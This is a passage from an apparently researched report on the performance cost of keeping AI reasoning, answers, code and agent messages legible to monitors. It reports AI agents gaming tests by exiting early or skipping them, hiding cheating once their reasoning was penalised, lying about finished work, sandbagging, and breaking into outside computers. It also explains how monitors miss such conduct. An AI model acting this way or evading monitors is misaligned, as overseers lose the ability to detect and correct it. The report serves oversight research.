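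*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the legible model's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct, so the legible model gave about twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI said the legible model kept half of the improvement, which implies that its accuracy started at around 40 percent.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solved 96 of 100 problems from the collection Kirchner and colleagues used. A model that solves nearly all such problems has little accuracy to lose on them, and we can't infer from them how much it would lose on harder work.

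The method also depended on the relative sizes of the two models, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases. Still, a developer who replaces an agent with a much stronger one may also need a new verifier.

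Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy is lost when answers must be checkable. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and what helps with one may hinder the other. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn the solution into a readable proof.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

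Kim and Lee followed this suggestion. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier but had to keep the same final answer.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must still accept a solution if its answer is correct, but the prover no longer has to be correct every time. They argued that a model can reasonably fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on the others.

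The translator also played two roles. The sneaky translator wrote convincing proofs of wrong answers, and received the right answer so that it could avoid it. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer even if it was wrong, but an especially convincing proof of a wrong answer lowered its reward.

Kim and Lee proved a theorem about a game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the translator then responds as well as it can. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translated solution with a correct answer and rejects every one with a wrong answer. The theorem describes the outcome for ideal players and does not guarantee that training real models will reach it.

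They then tested the models on 1,024 school maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of the solver's improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% | None |
| Solver, trained only to be correct | 57.0% | All |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% | Over 99% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% | 27% |

The solver and the translated answers differ by one problem. The older method did much worse here than in the original experiment, where it kept half of the improvement.

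The result is promising, but the experiment was small. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and Kim and Lee reported two rounds of training. They saw the translations become shorter and better structured but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

Kim and Lee also suggested that the original accuracy loss may have occurred because the single prover had to begin its proof without reasoning first. If this was the main cause, a model that reasons before it writes, as current reasoning models do, might avoid most of the loss without a separate translator.

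Translation also requires computation. If the translator is as large as the solver and writes about as much, it adds roughly 100 percent on Leike's scale, even though accuracy hardly changes.

### What the translated answer leaves out

A monitor can check the translated answer, but the translation doesn't have to show how the solver reached that answer. Suppose the retailer's agent recommends ordering 400 umbrellas because it has read a competitor's stolen sales plan. A translator could justify the same number using last year's sales and the weather forecast. The monitor might find that argument sound and would not learn about the stolen plan.

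Kim and Lee's training does not discourage the translator from departing from the solver's steps, because the translator's reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score. They also judge correctness by the final answer alone, so a proof with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. Kirchner and colleagues scored solutions by their final answers during training too, but they asked human judges to assess the solution itself.

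Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned, and argued that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. That argument is reasonable for a bridge calculation, but less so when a deployer worries about what an agent did to get its answer or what else it put in the file.

Separation does have an advantage for such a deployer. Kirchner and colleagues warned that training a model's chain of thought to look good might teach it to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the developer can avoid training the solver's reasoning this way. If the original reasoning is still readable, the monitor can check it for signs of misconduct and use the translation to check the answer.

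The method also suits maths answers better than programs or trained models. A maths answer is a single number that the translator can copy, but adding an explanation to a program or a trained model doesn't make the artifact itself easier to read.

### Whether a weaker model can follow the reasoning

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* studies models' original, untranslated reasoning. The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition maths, law-school admission questions and graduate-level science. For the problems that all 12 models had solved, two much smaller models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, were given the first part of the reasoning and had to continue from there.

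The main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the share of problems that the smaller models solve after seeing the first x percent of the reasoning, averaged over all the values of x tested. It is high if the reasoning helps the smaller models from early on.

A model could do well on this measure by stating the answer in its first line. The second-order measure guards against that by looking at where the weaker model first succeeds. If h(x) is the share of cases in which this happens at point x, and there are n points, the measure is

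−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n

It is close to 1 if the successes are spread evenly through the reasoning, and 0 if they all come at the same point.

More accurate models tended to have lower first-order scores, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81 percent, but came eleventh for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, however, shared third place for accuracy, at 70 percent, and came first and third for transfer, so the researchers' conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest is too strong. The correlation is also only about −0.17 if each model is counted once, by its overall ranks.

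Length made more difference, and models that wrote more were generally easier for the weaker models to follow, although the rankings remained similar after adjusting for length. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for transfer, averaged 5,716 tokens, while Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, averaged 686. Developers who train their models to reason briefly, which saves money, may therefore be removing steps that a weaker monitor needs.

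The researchers also asked small models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. On the maths problems, reasoning with higher transfer scores led to fewer false alarms. The correlation between transfer and precision, the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the law-school questions, higher transfer went with fewer false alarms but did not help the monitor find more of the planted errors. On the science questions, there was no benefit after adjusting for length, probably because the small monitors did not know enough science to judge even clear reasoning.

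These are correlations across models as released, so they do not establish how much accuracy GPT-OSS-120B would lose if OpenAI trained it to be easier to follow. They do suggest that ordinary training won't make a model easier to follow by itself, since the scores of three reward models, which developers use to grade answers in training, had almost no relation to transfer.

### The price of a fixed format

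A deployer can make outputs easier to check without any training by requiring a fixed format, such as a canonical form or a strict grammar. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the accuracy lost when ten models had to answer in JSON, which stores data in labelled fields, or in XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

Asking for answers in a set format lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight (downloadable) models on maths, science and logic problems, by between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. The loss was between 2.3 and 8.7 points when software enforced the format by blocking any token that would break it.

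Asking models to use a format reduced accuracy more than enforcing the format did. Lee and colleagues looked at 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when they only asked for the format. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent for free-form answers, 57.3 percent when the format was requested and 55.7 percent when it was enforced. Enforcement also raised the share of valid outputs from 56 to 92 percent. A deployer who already asks for a format can therefore usually enforce it with little further loss of accuracy. One exception was GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 59 points on maths when software enforced an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem instead of a solution.

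As in Kim and Lee's experiment, separating answering from formatting helped. When the open-weight models answered freely and then reformatted their answers in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in two. Using two passes roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the models think before answering improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

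Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy on these problems when Lee and colleagues only asked for a format. Fan's results seem to contradict this, since Haiku 4.5's accuracy on harder competition problems fell from 88.7 percent to 52.5 percent when it had to answer in JSON.

The two experiments used very different forms. Fan's long form required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 percent of the answers hit the limit. When Fan raised it to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84.0 percent. A short form with one field for reasoning caused no loss. Most of Haiku's loss therefore came from combining a long form with a low token limit, which a deployer can easily fix.

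The older GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without reaching the limit, so space wasn't the whole explanation. Fan argues that following a format and solving a problem compete for a model's limited capacity, so strong models lose accuracy only on problems near the edge of their ability. On 133 difficult competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent, a difference of seven problems that could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first scored 93 percent with the long form, showing no loss, but scored 60 and 63 percent in later repeats. Fan blamed a change in the service that runs the model, since the model's other results held steady. The discrepancy still makes it harder to be confident that strong models are unaffected.

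The worst result bears directly on agents, which act by filling in forms called tool calls. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a tool call, the model wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 percent. The retailer should let its agent reason before filling in a form, and keep the form short.

### Readable code and fast code

Readable layout in program code takes up tokens without improving models' accuracy. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed indentation, spaces and line breaks that help people read code but don't affect what it does. Models had 24.5 percent fewer code tokens to read on average, and the ten models tested completed the code about as well as before. The team also built a tool that converts code between the compact and readable layouts in about 76 milliseconds. Agents could exchange compact code,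 and the monitor could restore a standard layout before inspecting it, which would also remove any information hidden in the spacing.

Clear names and a sensible structure are harder to add. In *RobuNFR*, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 for code that was correct and also readable, well designed, reliable or fast. The share of programs that passed their tests at the first attempt fell by up to 39 percent. That is the largest drop across all four demands and many wordings of them, so it cannot be attributed to readability alone.

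Lin and colleagues also compared asking for correct, readable code in one step with asking the model to improve a finished program. The first approach generally produced more correct programs, while the second made the code more readable but more often broke it. In the maths experiments, solving first and rewriting later worked better, probably because a maths translator only has to preserve one number, while almost any change to a program can alter what it does. A deployer who has an agent tidy its code should run the tests again afterwards.

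The loss can be small if the developer doesn't adjust the model too strongly. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) describes making models' code more readable by adjusting their internal activations. Correctness declined as the adjustments grew stronger, but with one carefully chosen combination of adjustments, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote significantly more readable code and lost only 0.79 percent in correctness. Ordinary readability may not require much adjustment. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports that code written by language models is broadly as readable as code written by people, although it has different faults.

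Speed conflicts more seriously with readability. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that an AI has made fast at the expense of clarity. *SysLLMatic* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to speed up existing software. On a set of Java programs, the faster code was harder to maintain on average, and a standard measure of complexity, based on the number of separate paths through the code, rose by up to 21 percent. The models were not told to keep the code maintainable, so these results may overstate the conflict.

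Experts can often make code faster while keeping it maintainable. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) compares how experts and language models speed up real software. The experts' changes were easier to maintain and tended to restructure the code so that it did less work for each item. Some of the models' changes relied on details of the test data, such as the exact shape of a table, and would have lost their advantage if the data had changed slightly. During the benchmark's development, some agents tried to detect that they were being timed, or to save results from one run for the next. Such tricks would improve an agent's score on a speed test, but a reviewer who can read the code might notice them.

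A developer can also train a model to explain its optimisations. *PerfCoder* (2025) describes a model that learns to state a human-readable strategy and then write code that follows it, and reports considerable gains in speed. Its training rewards a strategy only if the resulting code runs faster, which ties the explanation to the code more closely than Kim and Lee's proofs are tied to their solver's reasoning.

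None of these results shows how much speed is lost in general by making code readable. A retailer that needs the fastest program could keep a slower, readable version alongside it and compare the two programs' forecasts on the same sales data. Running both takes extra computing, and the comparison will miss any difference that appears only on data the retailer hasn't tried.

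## The cost of keeping reasoning and messages between agents in words

People can test a fast program even if its code is obscure, but they can't inspect an agent's reasoning unless the model writes it down. A developer could let models do more of their reasoning in numbers instead of words, and let agents send those numbers to each other. The agents would often work faster, and sometimes more accurately, but the monitor could check only their actions and finished artifacts.

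### What a monitor misses without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning. OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time on coding tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model earned its reward when a program passed all its tests, and it discovered two ways to cheat, known as reward hacking, that worked on almost every task. One ended the run before all the tests had taken place, and the other made the software skip them.

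GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored the agent in two setups. In one it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and in the other it also read the agent's reasoning. The researchers could find both tricks afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how often each had happened.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks together | Share of flags that were one of the two tricks |
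|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Without the reasoning, the monitor missed 40 percent of the cheating, eight times as much as with it, even though the code was ordinary and the tricks were crude. A rule that made every artifact legible but left the reasoning unreadable would put monitors in the same position. A current monitor would probably read the code better, but current agents can also cheat more subtly. The slightly lower figure in the last column may not be a real drawback, because both monitors were looking for any kind of cheating and some of the other flags may have been correct.

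### OpenAI's three kinds of test

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the comparison to 13 evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They gave a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, a record of an agent's work and asked it to predict some property of the agent's behaviour. They scored its predictions against the right answers, which they found in three ways.

- *Intervention tests* change the prompt and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, the researchers add a hint that a professor favours answer D. If the agent then picks D more often, the monitor should find signs of the hint in its reasoning.
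- *Process tests* use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid solutions, so if the agent gets the answer right, the monitor should find at least one of them in the reasoning.
- *Outcome-property tests* use tasks whose result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible but the program passes its tests, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor should predict this.

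The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and TNR is how often the monitor correctly clears a case when the property is absent. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Process tests use only TPR, because an agent with a wrong answer may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake.

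The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can compare an agent that cheats often with one that rarely does. A deployer still has to consider the frequency. A monitor that is right 99 percent of the time, both when the behaviour is present and when it is absent, scores 0.98. But if one delivery in a thousand is bad, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real one.

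Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the agent might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint then accounts for at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71 percent

of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for detection if it flags at least that share. This is lenient. If the agent followed the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guessed, the hint was behind 94 percent of the D answers, and the monitor could overlook a quarter of those and still get full marks.

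Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Scores rose with the length of the reasoning and were quite low when the monitor had only actions or a short chain of thought.

Reasoning was less informative when misbehaviour required little thought. In one group of tasks, the agent's tools had failed and it could simply lie about having finished. Guan and colleagues found cases in which the agent's reasoning gave no sign of the lie. All their monitors were OpenAI models, so OpenAI's agents may have scored better than others partly because agent and monitor phrased things in similar ways.

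*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a simpler measure. A language model grades reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly. The method doesn't require examples of misbehaviour. However, it measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that are trying to evade a monitor.

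### Weaknesses in the tests

Researchers found several problems with OpenAI's tests in 2026, and OpenAI corrected one of them. During one long training run, the original scoring showed monitorability falling on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the fall to chance. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the scoring was penalizing the monitor for failing to explain ordinary mistakes. The new method uses 60 percent of the samples to decide whether the prompt change had a real effect, and scores the monitor only on the rest. From about step 600 of the run, too few problems passed this filter for OpenAI to report a score.

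In a replication with three small DeepSeek models, filtering left only 3 to 5 percent of the problems in one maths collection and 16 to 24 percent in two others. The problems that pass also differ between models, so a comparison between two models may rest on different sets of questions.

Also, some of the coding tasks meant to be impossible could be solved. Many of these tasks require a program several times shorter than a known solution. In one, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program with 93. The test would have counted this as cheating and marked down a monitor that found nothing wrong. When the limit was absurdly low, the model sometimes wrote that it must be a typo and changed the test to match what it took to be the intention. It is debatable whether this is cheating. On the tasks with length limits, a stricter definition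 of cheating raised a version of the monitor's score by about 17 percentage points.

Only the outcome-property tests involve harmful actions. This is a more serious criticism for a deployer, because an agent that names the theorem it used may still not mention a theft.

It is also unclear what a good score implies about an agent that wants to hide something. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models' results on six of OpenAI's tests with how well the models can control their reasoning on request, such as by adopting a style or avoiding a subject. The relationship between control and monitorability varied with the kind of control and the kind of test. Developers can also overlook a model's ability to control its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this ability than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google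 released it because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

These weaknesses make small differences between models hard to trust. They cast much less doubt on the main result, that a monitor detects more with the reasoning than without it, because Baker and colleagues found the same thing in real training with a different method.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The monitorability tax is the performance or computing that a developer gives up to keep a model's behaviour easy to monitor. It differs from the legibility tax on answers because the answer itself may not change.

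A large model can do more work on each token than a small one, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI tested this by training a family of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of a hundred. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, then compared them at equal levels of ability. A developer could usually replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more. The smaller model would be nearly as capable and considerably easier to monitor, but would need more computing for each answer.

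The computation for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens written, so the extra computing depends on the ratio of the two models' sizes and the ratio of their answers' lengths. If the smaller model has a tenth of the parameters but writes thirty times as many tokens, it needs about three times the computing, a tax of 200 percent on the scale Leike proposed for such losses. The monitor also has thirty times as much to read, and the user may have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account.

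OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and one was well off the trend. It measured ability on the kinds of task that the models had trained on. A small model might lose more ability on unfamiliar work, which is much of what businesses want agents for.

Instead of accepting the tax on every answer, a deployer can ask follow-up questions. After an agent finishes, the monitor asks, for example, whether it did anything improper, and reads the reasoning the agent writes before replying. In preliminary experiments, this improved monitorability, especially for agents that had reasoned only briefly at first. The reasoning helped more than the replies because it revealed more. Since the questions come afterwards, the retailer could ask them only about deliveries that looked suspicious or affected payments.

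### Penalties that teach concealment

If reasoning about cheating helps a monitor find cheating, a developer may be tempted to penalise that reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried such a penalty on a less advanced model. They gave it coding tasks and told it not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. Under the ordinary reward, the model increasingly cheated by changing the tests, and described this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught almost all the cheating.

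They then trained another copy that was rewarded only if the program passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the reasoning. This copy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The model would discuss sensible fixes and then change a test so that it passed automatically. Without a separate way to detect cheating, the developer would have seen only that the model's behavior had improved.

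Google later reported a similar result in its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over that run, the model used words related to reward hacking 61 percent less often, while features associated with hacking rose by 26 percent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

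If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reward no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the rise in silent hacks. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

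A narrow penalty may reduce monitorability less. Guan and colleagues trained a model not to mention three topics covered by their tests, and monitorability fell slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its actions hard to predict, monitorability fell sharply. The reasoning became much shorter, and some of it eventually became filler words such as "Weasel".

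Rewarding a model for how it writes its reasoning is likely to make that reasoning harder to monitor if the model can't earn the reward while describing honestly what it is doing. For example, a model rewarded both for cheating and for never mentioning it can't earn both rewards and reason honestly, whereas a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still write in capitals that it is about to cheat. In experiments from 2026 on tracking coin flips and inserting backdoors into code, monitorability fell under rewards that conflicted with honest reasoning and stayed high under those that did not. A length penalty was one of the rewards that lowered it, because the model started using abbreviations that no longer made clear what it was tracking.

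### Rejecting finished work instead

A developer can also leave training unchanged and use the monitor to reject finished work that looks suspicious, after which the agent tries again. A rule requiring legible artifacts would normally work this way. Baker and colleagues compared the two approaches by allowing up to 32 attempts at each task.

Early in training, the agent penalised for its reasoning solved more tasks than the ordinary agent behind the gate, without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through training, its cheating began to rise quickly, while the amount of the ordinary agent's cheating that got past the gate stayed low. Later, the ordinary agent cheated so often and so openly that it frequently failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

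The arithmetic is simple if the monitor never rejects honest work and each attempt is independent. Let b be the share of attempts that cheat and r the share of those that the monitor catches. The share of accepted work that cheats is then

b(1 − r) / (1 − br)

and each acceptance takes an average of 1/(1 − br) attempts, if there is no limit. Suppose half of the attempts cheat. With r = 0.95, the gate reduces cheating in accepted work to about 5 percent and needs 1.9 attempts per acceptance. If training has taught the agent to hide its intentions and r has fallen to zero, the gate accepts everything on the first attempt, and half of the accepted work cheats.

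The gate therefore costs more to run and sometimes yields no work. But it lets the developer see that the agent has a problem, whereas penalising the agent may hide the problem. A gate can't remove cheating that the monitor misses, so the cheating that remains will be the kind that this particular monitor is worst at detecting.

A gate also becomes a training reward if the developer later trains the agent on the work that passed. Baker and colleagues described a weaker version of this problem at OpenAI, where researchers used the monitor's flags to find and repair faulty training tasks. They worried that hacks the monitor missed could survive and spread, although they had found no evidence of this.

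Rewarding an agent for legible final outputs, such as code and reports, is safer than rewarding it for innocent-looking reasoning, but it can still change the reasoning because the same weights produce both. A developer who trains an agent this way should check that its reasoning remains as informative as before.

### The accuracy lost by reasoning in one language

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model in 2025 with a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. An earlier version, trained only for correct results, had mixed languages and was hard to read. The reward was the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly reduced performance, but accepted this to make the reasoning easier to read. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left maths results about the same and made coding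 results slightly worse.

This is the most direct measurement of what a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable, and the loss was small. The reward should also leave the model free to describe its actions honestly, since it can discuss cheating in good English. But keeping to one language guarantees only that a reader will recognise the words, so a text that makes no sense could still score perfectly.

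Arun Jose's 2025 study of 14 reasoning models found a much larger figure, a 53 percent drop in accuracy when a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning. Most of the models, apart from Claude models, sometimes produced reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave a readable answer. The reasoning became harder to follow on harder questions.

Jose measured a large loss after deleting parts of an argument the model had already built, which is different from training a model to reason legibly. A mathematician would also struggle with a proof that was missing half its lines. When Jose had models answer the same question repeatedly, the more legible attempts were no less accurate than the others. The obscure passages may have contained useful work, but the model could often reach the answer without them. DeepSeek's small loss is therefore a better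 guide than Jose's large one to what a developer would lose by training for legibility, at least for models of that generation.

### Agents that exchange numbers instead of words

When one agent sends another a note, it turns its internal state into words, and the second agent has to process those words from the beginning. Some researchers let the agents skip this step. The first agent passes on its activations, or the stored calculations it would have used to continue writing, and the second agent works from those directly.

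Experiments in 2025 found that agents save a lot of time by sharing their internal calculations instead of exchanging text. Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li combined the activations of two models partway through their calculations, and reported results up to 27 percent better than when the models exchanged text, with less than a quarter of the computing. A method called Cache-to-Cache, which trains a small network to translate one model's stored calculations for another, was roughly 3 to 5 percent more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast. In LatentMAS, several agents share a working memory of these calculations. It used 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text and ran about four times as fast, but was only a few percent more accurate.

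Agents that use only words may write three to six times as many tokens as agents that don't, and take two to four times as long. These experiments used fairly small open models on standard test questions, where the agents had no reason to hide anything and nobody had to audit the result. They provide little evidence of how much a team of frontier agents would gain from not being limited to words on a project that lasts for days.

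The monitor's loss is easier to estimate. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. A single internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. Much of that content may be noise to the recipient, but the monitor can't tell which part. A trusted model also can't paraphrase the numbers as it would a note, because nobody knows which changes would preserve the meaning.

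Many deployers would lose nothing under a rule that agents must communicate in words. Exchanging internal states requires access to both models' internals, and usually either two copies of the same model or a translator trained for the pair. A retailer that rents agents from two companies, for example, gets only text from each. The models' developers, however, can connect hundreds of copies of one model to each other, and they would save the most by dropping words.

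### The dispute over Astra

How much a model may think without writing became a public question on September 1, 2026, when *The Information* reported on OpenAI's Astra model. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises the report and the reaction to it.

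An ordinary language model sends each token through a fixed stack of layers once, then has to output a token before it can reason further. The number of steps it can take between outputs is called its depth. A looped model sends its calculations through some of the same layers again, so it can take more steps before each output. This gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but the extra steps never appear in the chain of thought. Researchers call this kind of hidden reasoning "neuralese".

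Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, from 2023, could not do much reasoning without writing it down. If Astra's computation is at most twice as deep, it still has to write down much of its reasoning on a hard problem.

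The reply is reassuring about long, complicated plans, but some misconduct needs no written reasoning. Baker and colleagues had pointed out that models which don't reason in writing, such as GPT-4o, are still fairly capable. Depth also measures only how many steps are available to a model, not how much it has learned to do with them. And outsiders can't tell from a comparison with GPT-4 whether Astra is deeper than the models it was replacing. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's statement.

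Some critics objected more to the move away from readable reasoning than to how far it went. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The paper's many signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The critics thought that a company that gives up any monitorability for performance breaks a norm that protects everyone, because its competitors will then feel free to go further. Ryan Greenblatt, who had studied paraphrasing at Redwood Research, thought that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) argued that the technique could make monitoring difficult or impossible just after OpenAI had acknowledged that better monitoring might have prevented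 its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

A strict norm of "no hidden recurrence" has the advantage of being much easier to observe than a limit on the amount of recurrence. The objection is that ordinary models already do some hidden reasoning, and larger ones do more without any change of design, so a developer who avoided recurrence but trained a much bigger model could lose as much monitorability. Results on OpenAI's own tests would therefore be more informative than a figure for depth. In April, OpenAI committed to publishing such results for its future reasoning models for as long as monitoring chains of thought remained an important part of its safety strategy.

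### Letting outsiders see the trade

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 10, 2026) recommends that companies disclose enough for outsiders to judge the tradeoff between performance and monitorability. It does not call for companies to give up these designs.

Companies would first report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, roughly the longest chain of calculation that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. To avoid revealing the design, they could express it as a multiple of the depth of an openly available model. A third party could verify the figure by interviewing employees, if employees could also report false claims to it. The disclosures would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, as long as they matched the best public models of six months earlier. A company could then abandon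 a hard-to-monitor design before investing too much in it.

Companies would also publish evidence about monitorability and let outside experts check it. In one of Redwood's suggested tests, a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret malicious one while a monitor reads its reasoning. Researchers first ask the model not to get caught, then improve the prompt, then train the model to evade the monitor. The training matters because a model could otherwise do badly at evasion on purpose to look monitorable. Finally, each company would publish a policy on which designs it considers risky and how it weighs that risk against performance.

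Depth is a weaker measure for messages between agents. Redwood notes that agents could communicate a great deal by sharing parts of their stored calculations, while adding little to the depth. It therefore wants companies to state separately whether their agents exchange internal states or store shared memories as internal states. This would be the most useful disclosure for anyone who wants to enforce legibility between agents, and it would reveal little about a model's design.

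The proposal would not require companies to accept slower or less capable models. O'Keefe and Winter go further in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), arguing that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. They are concerned with accountability, and begin with the 2026 incidents in which companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers. Accountability is a reason to keep reasoning in words even if a monitor could catch every bad action without it. After an incident, investigators may need to determine whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them, and its actions can look identical either way. A written chain of thought is imperfect evidence of which happened, but a company can't produce one later if the agent didn't reason in words.

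Experts consulted by the UK's AI Security Institute expect monitoring to get harder. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and, in 2026, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. They examined five sources of evidence about an AI system: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, the Institute was treating the change as under way in its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

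OpenAI's measurements seem to suggest otherwise. In two of its large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early on and then stayed broadly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the second run. But OpenAI was testing whether more reinforcement learning makes existing designs harder to monitor, while the Institute's experts also considered future designs and training methods. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report such changes, build systems so that overseers keep their access, and invest in other methods in case the current ones fail.

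## How often legitimate code and files look unreadable

An agent can reason entirely in plain words and still produce an unreadable file, and honest programmers publish such files every day. Field studies show how common these files are, and tests of malware detectors show how often a monitor will mistake them for harmful ones.

### Why honest programmers publish unreadable code

Suppose the script that works out delivery prices on the retailer's website has clear names, comments and spacing. Before publishing it, the retailer runs a tool that shortens every name to a letter or two and deletes the comments and spaces. This is called minification. The script does the same job, but it is smaller, so the page loads faster. The retailer keeps the readable original for its own programmers.

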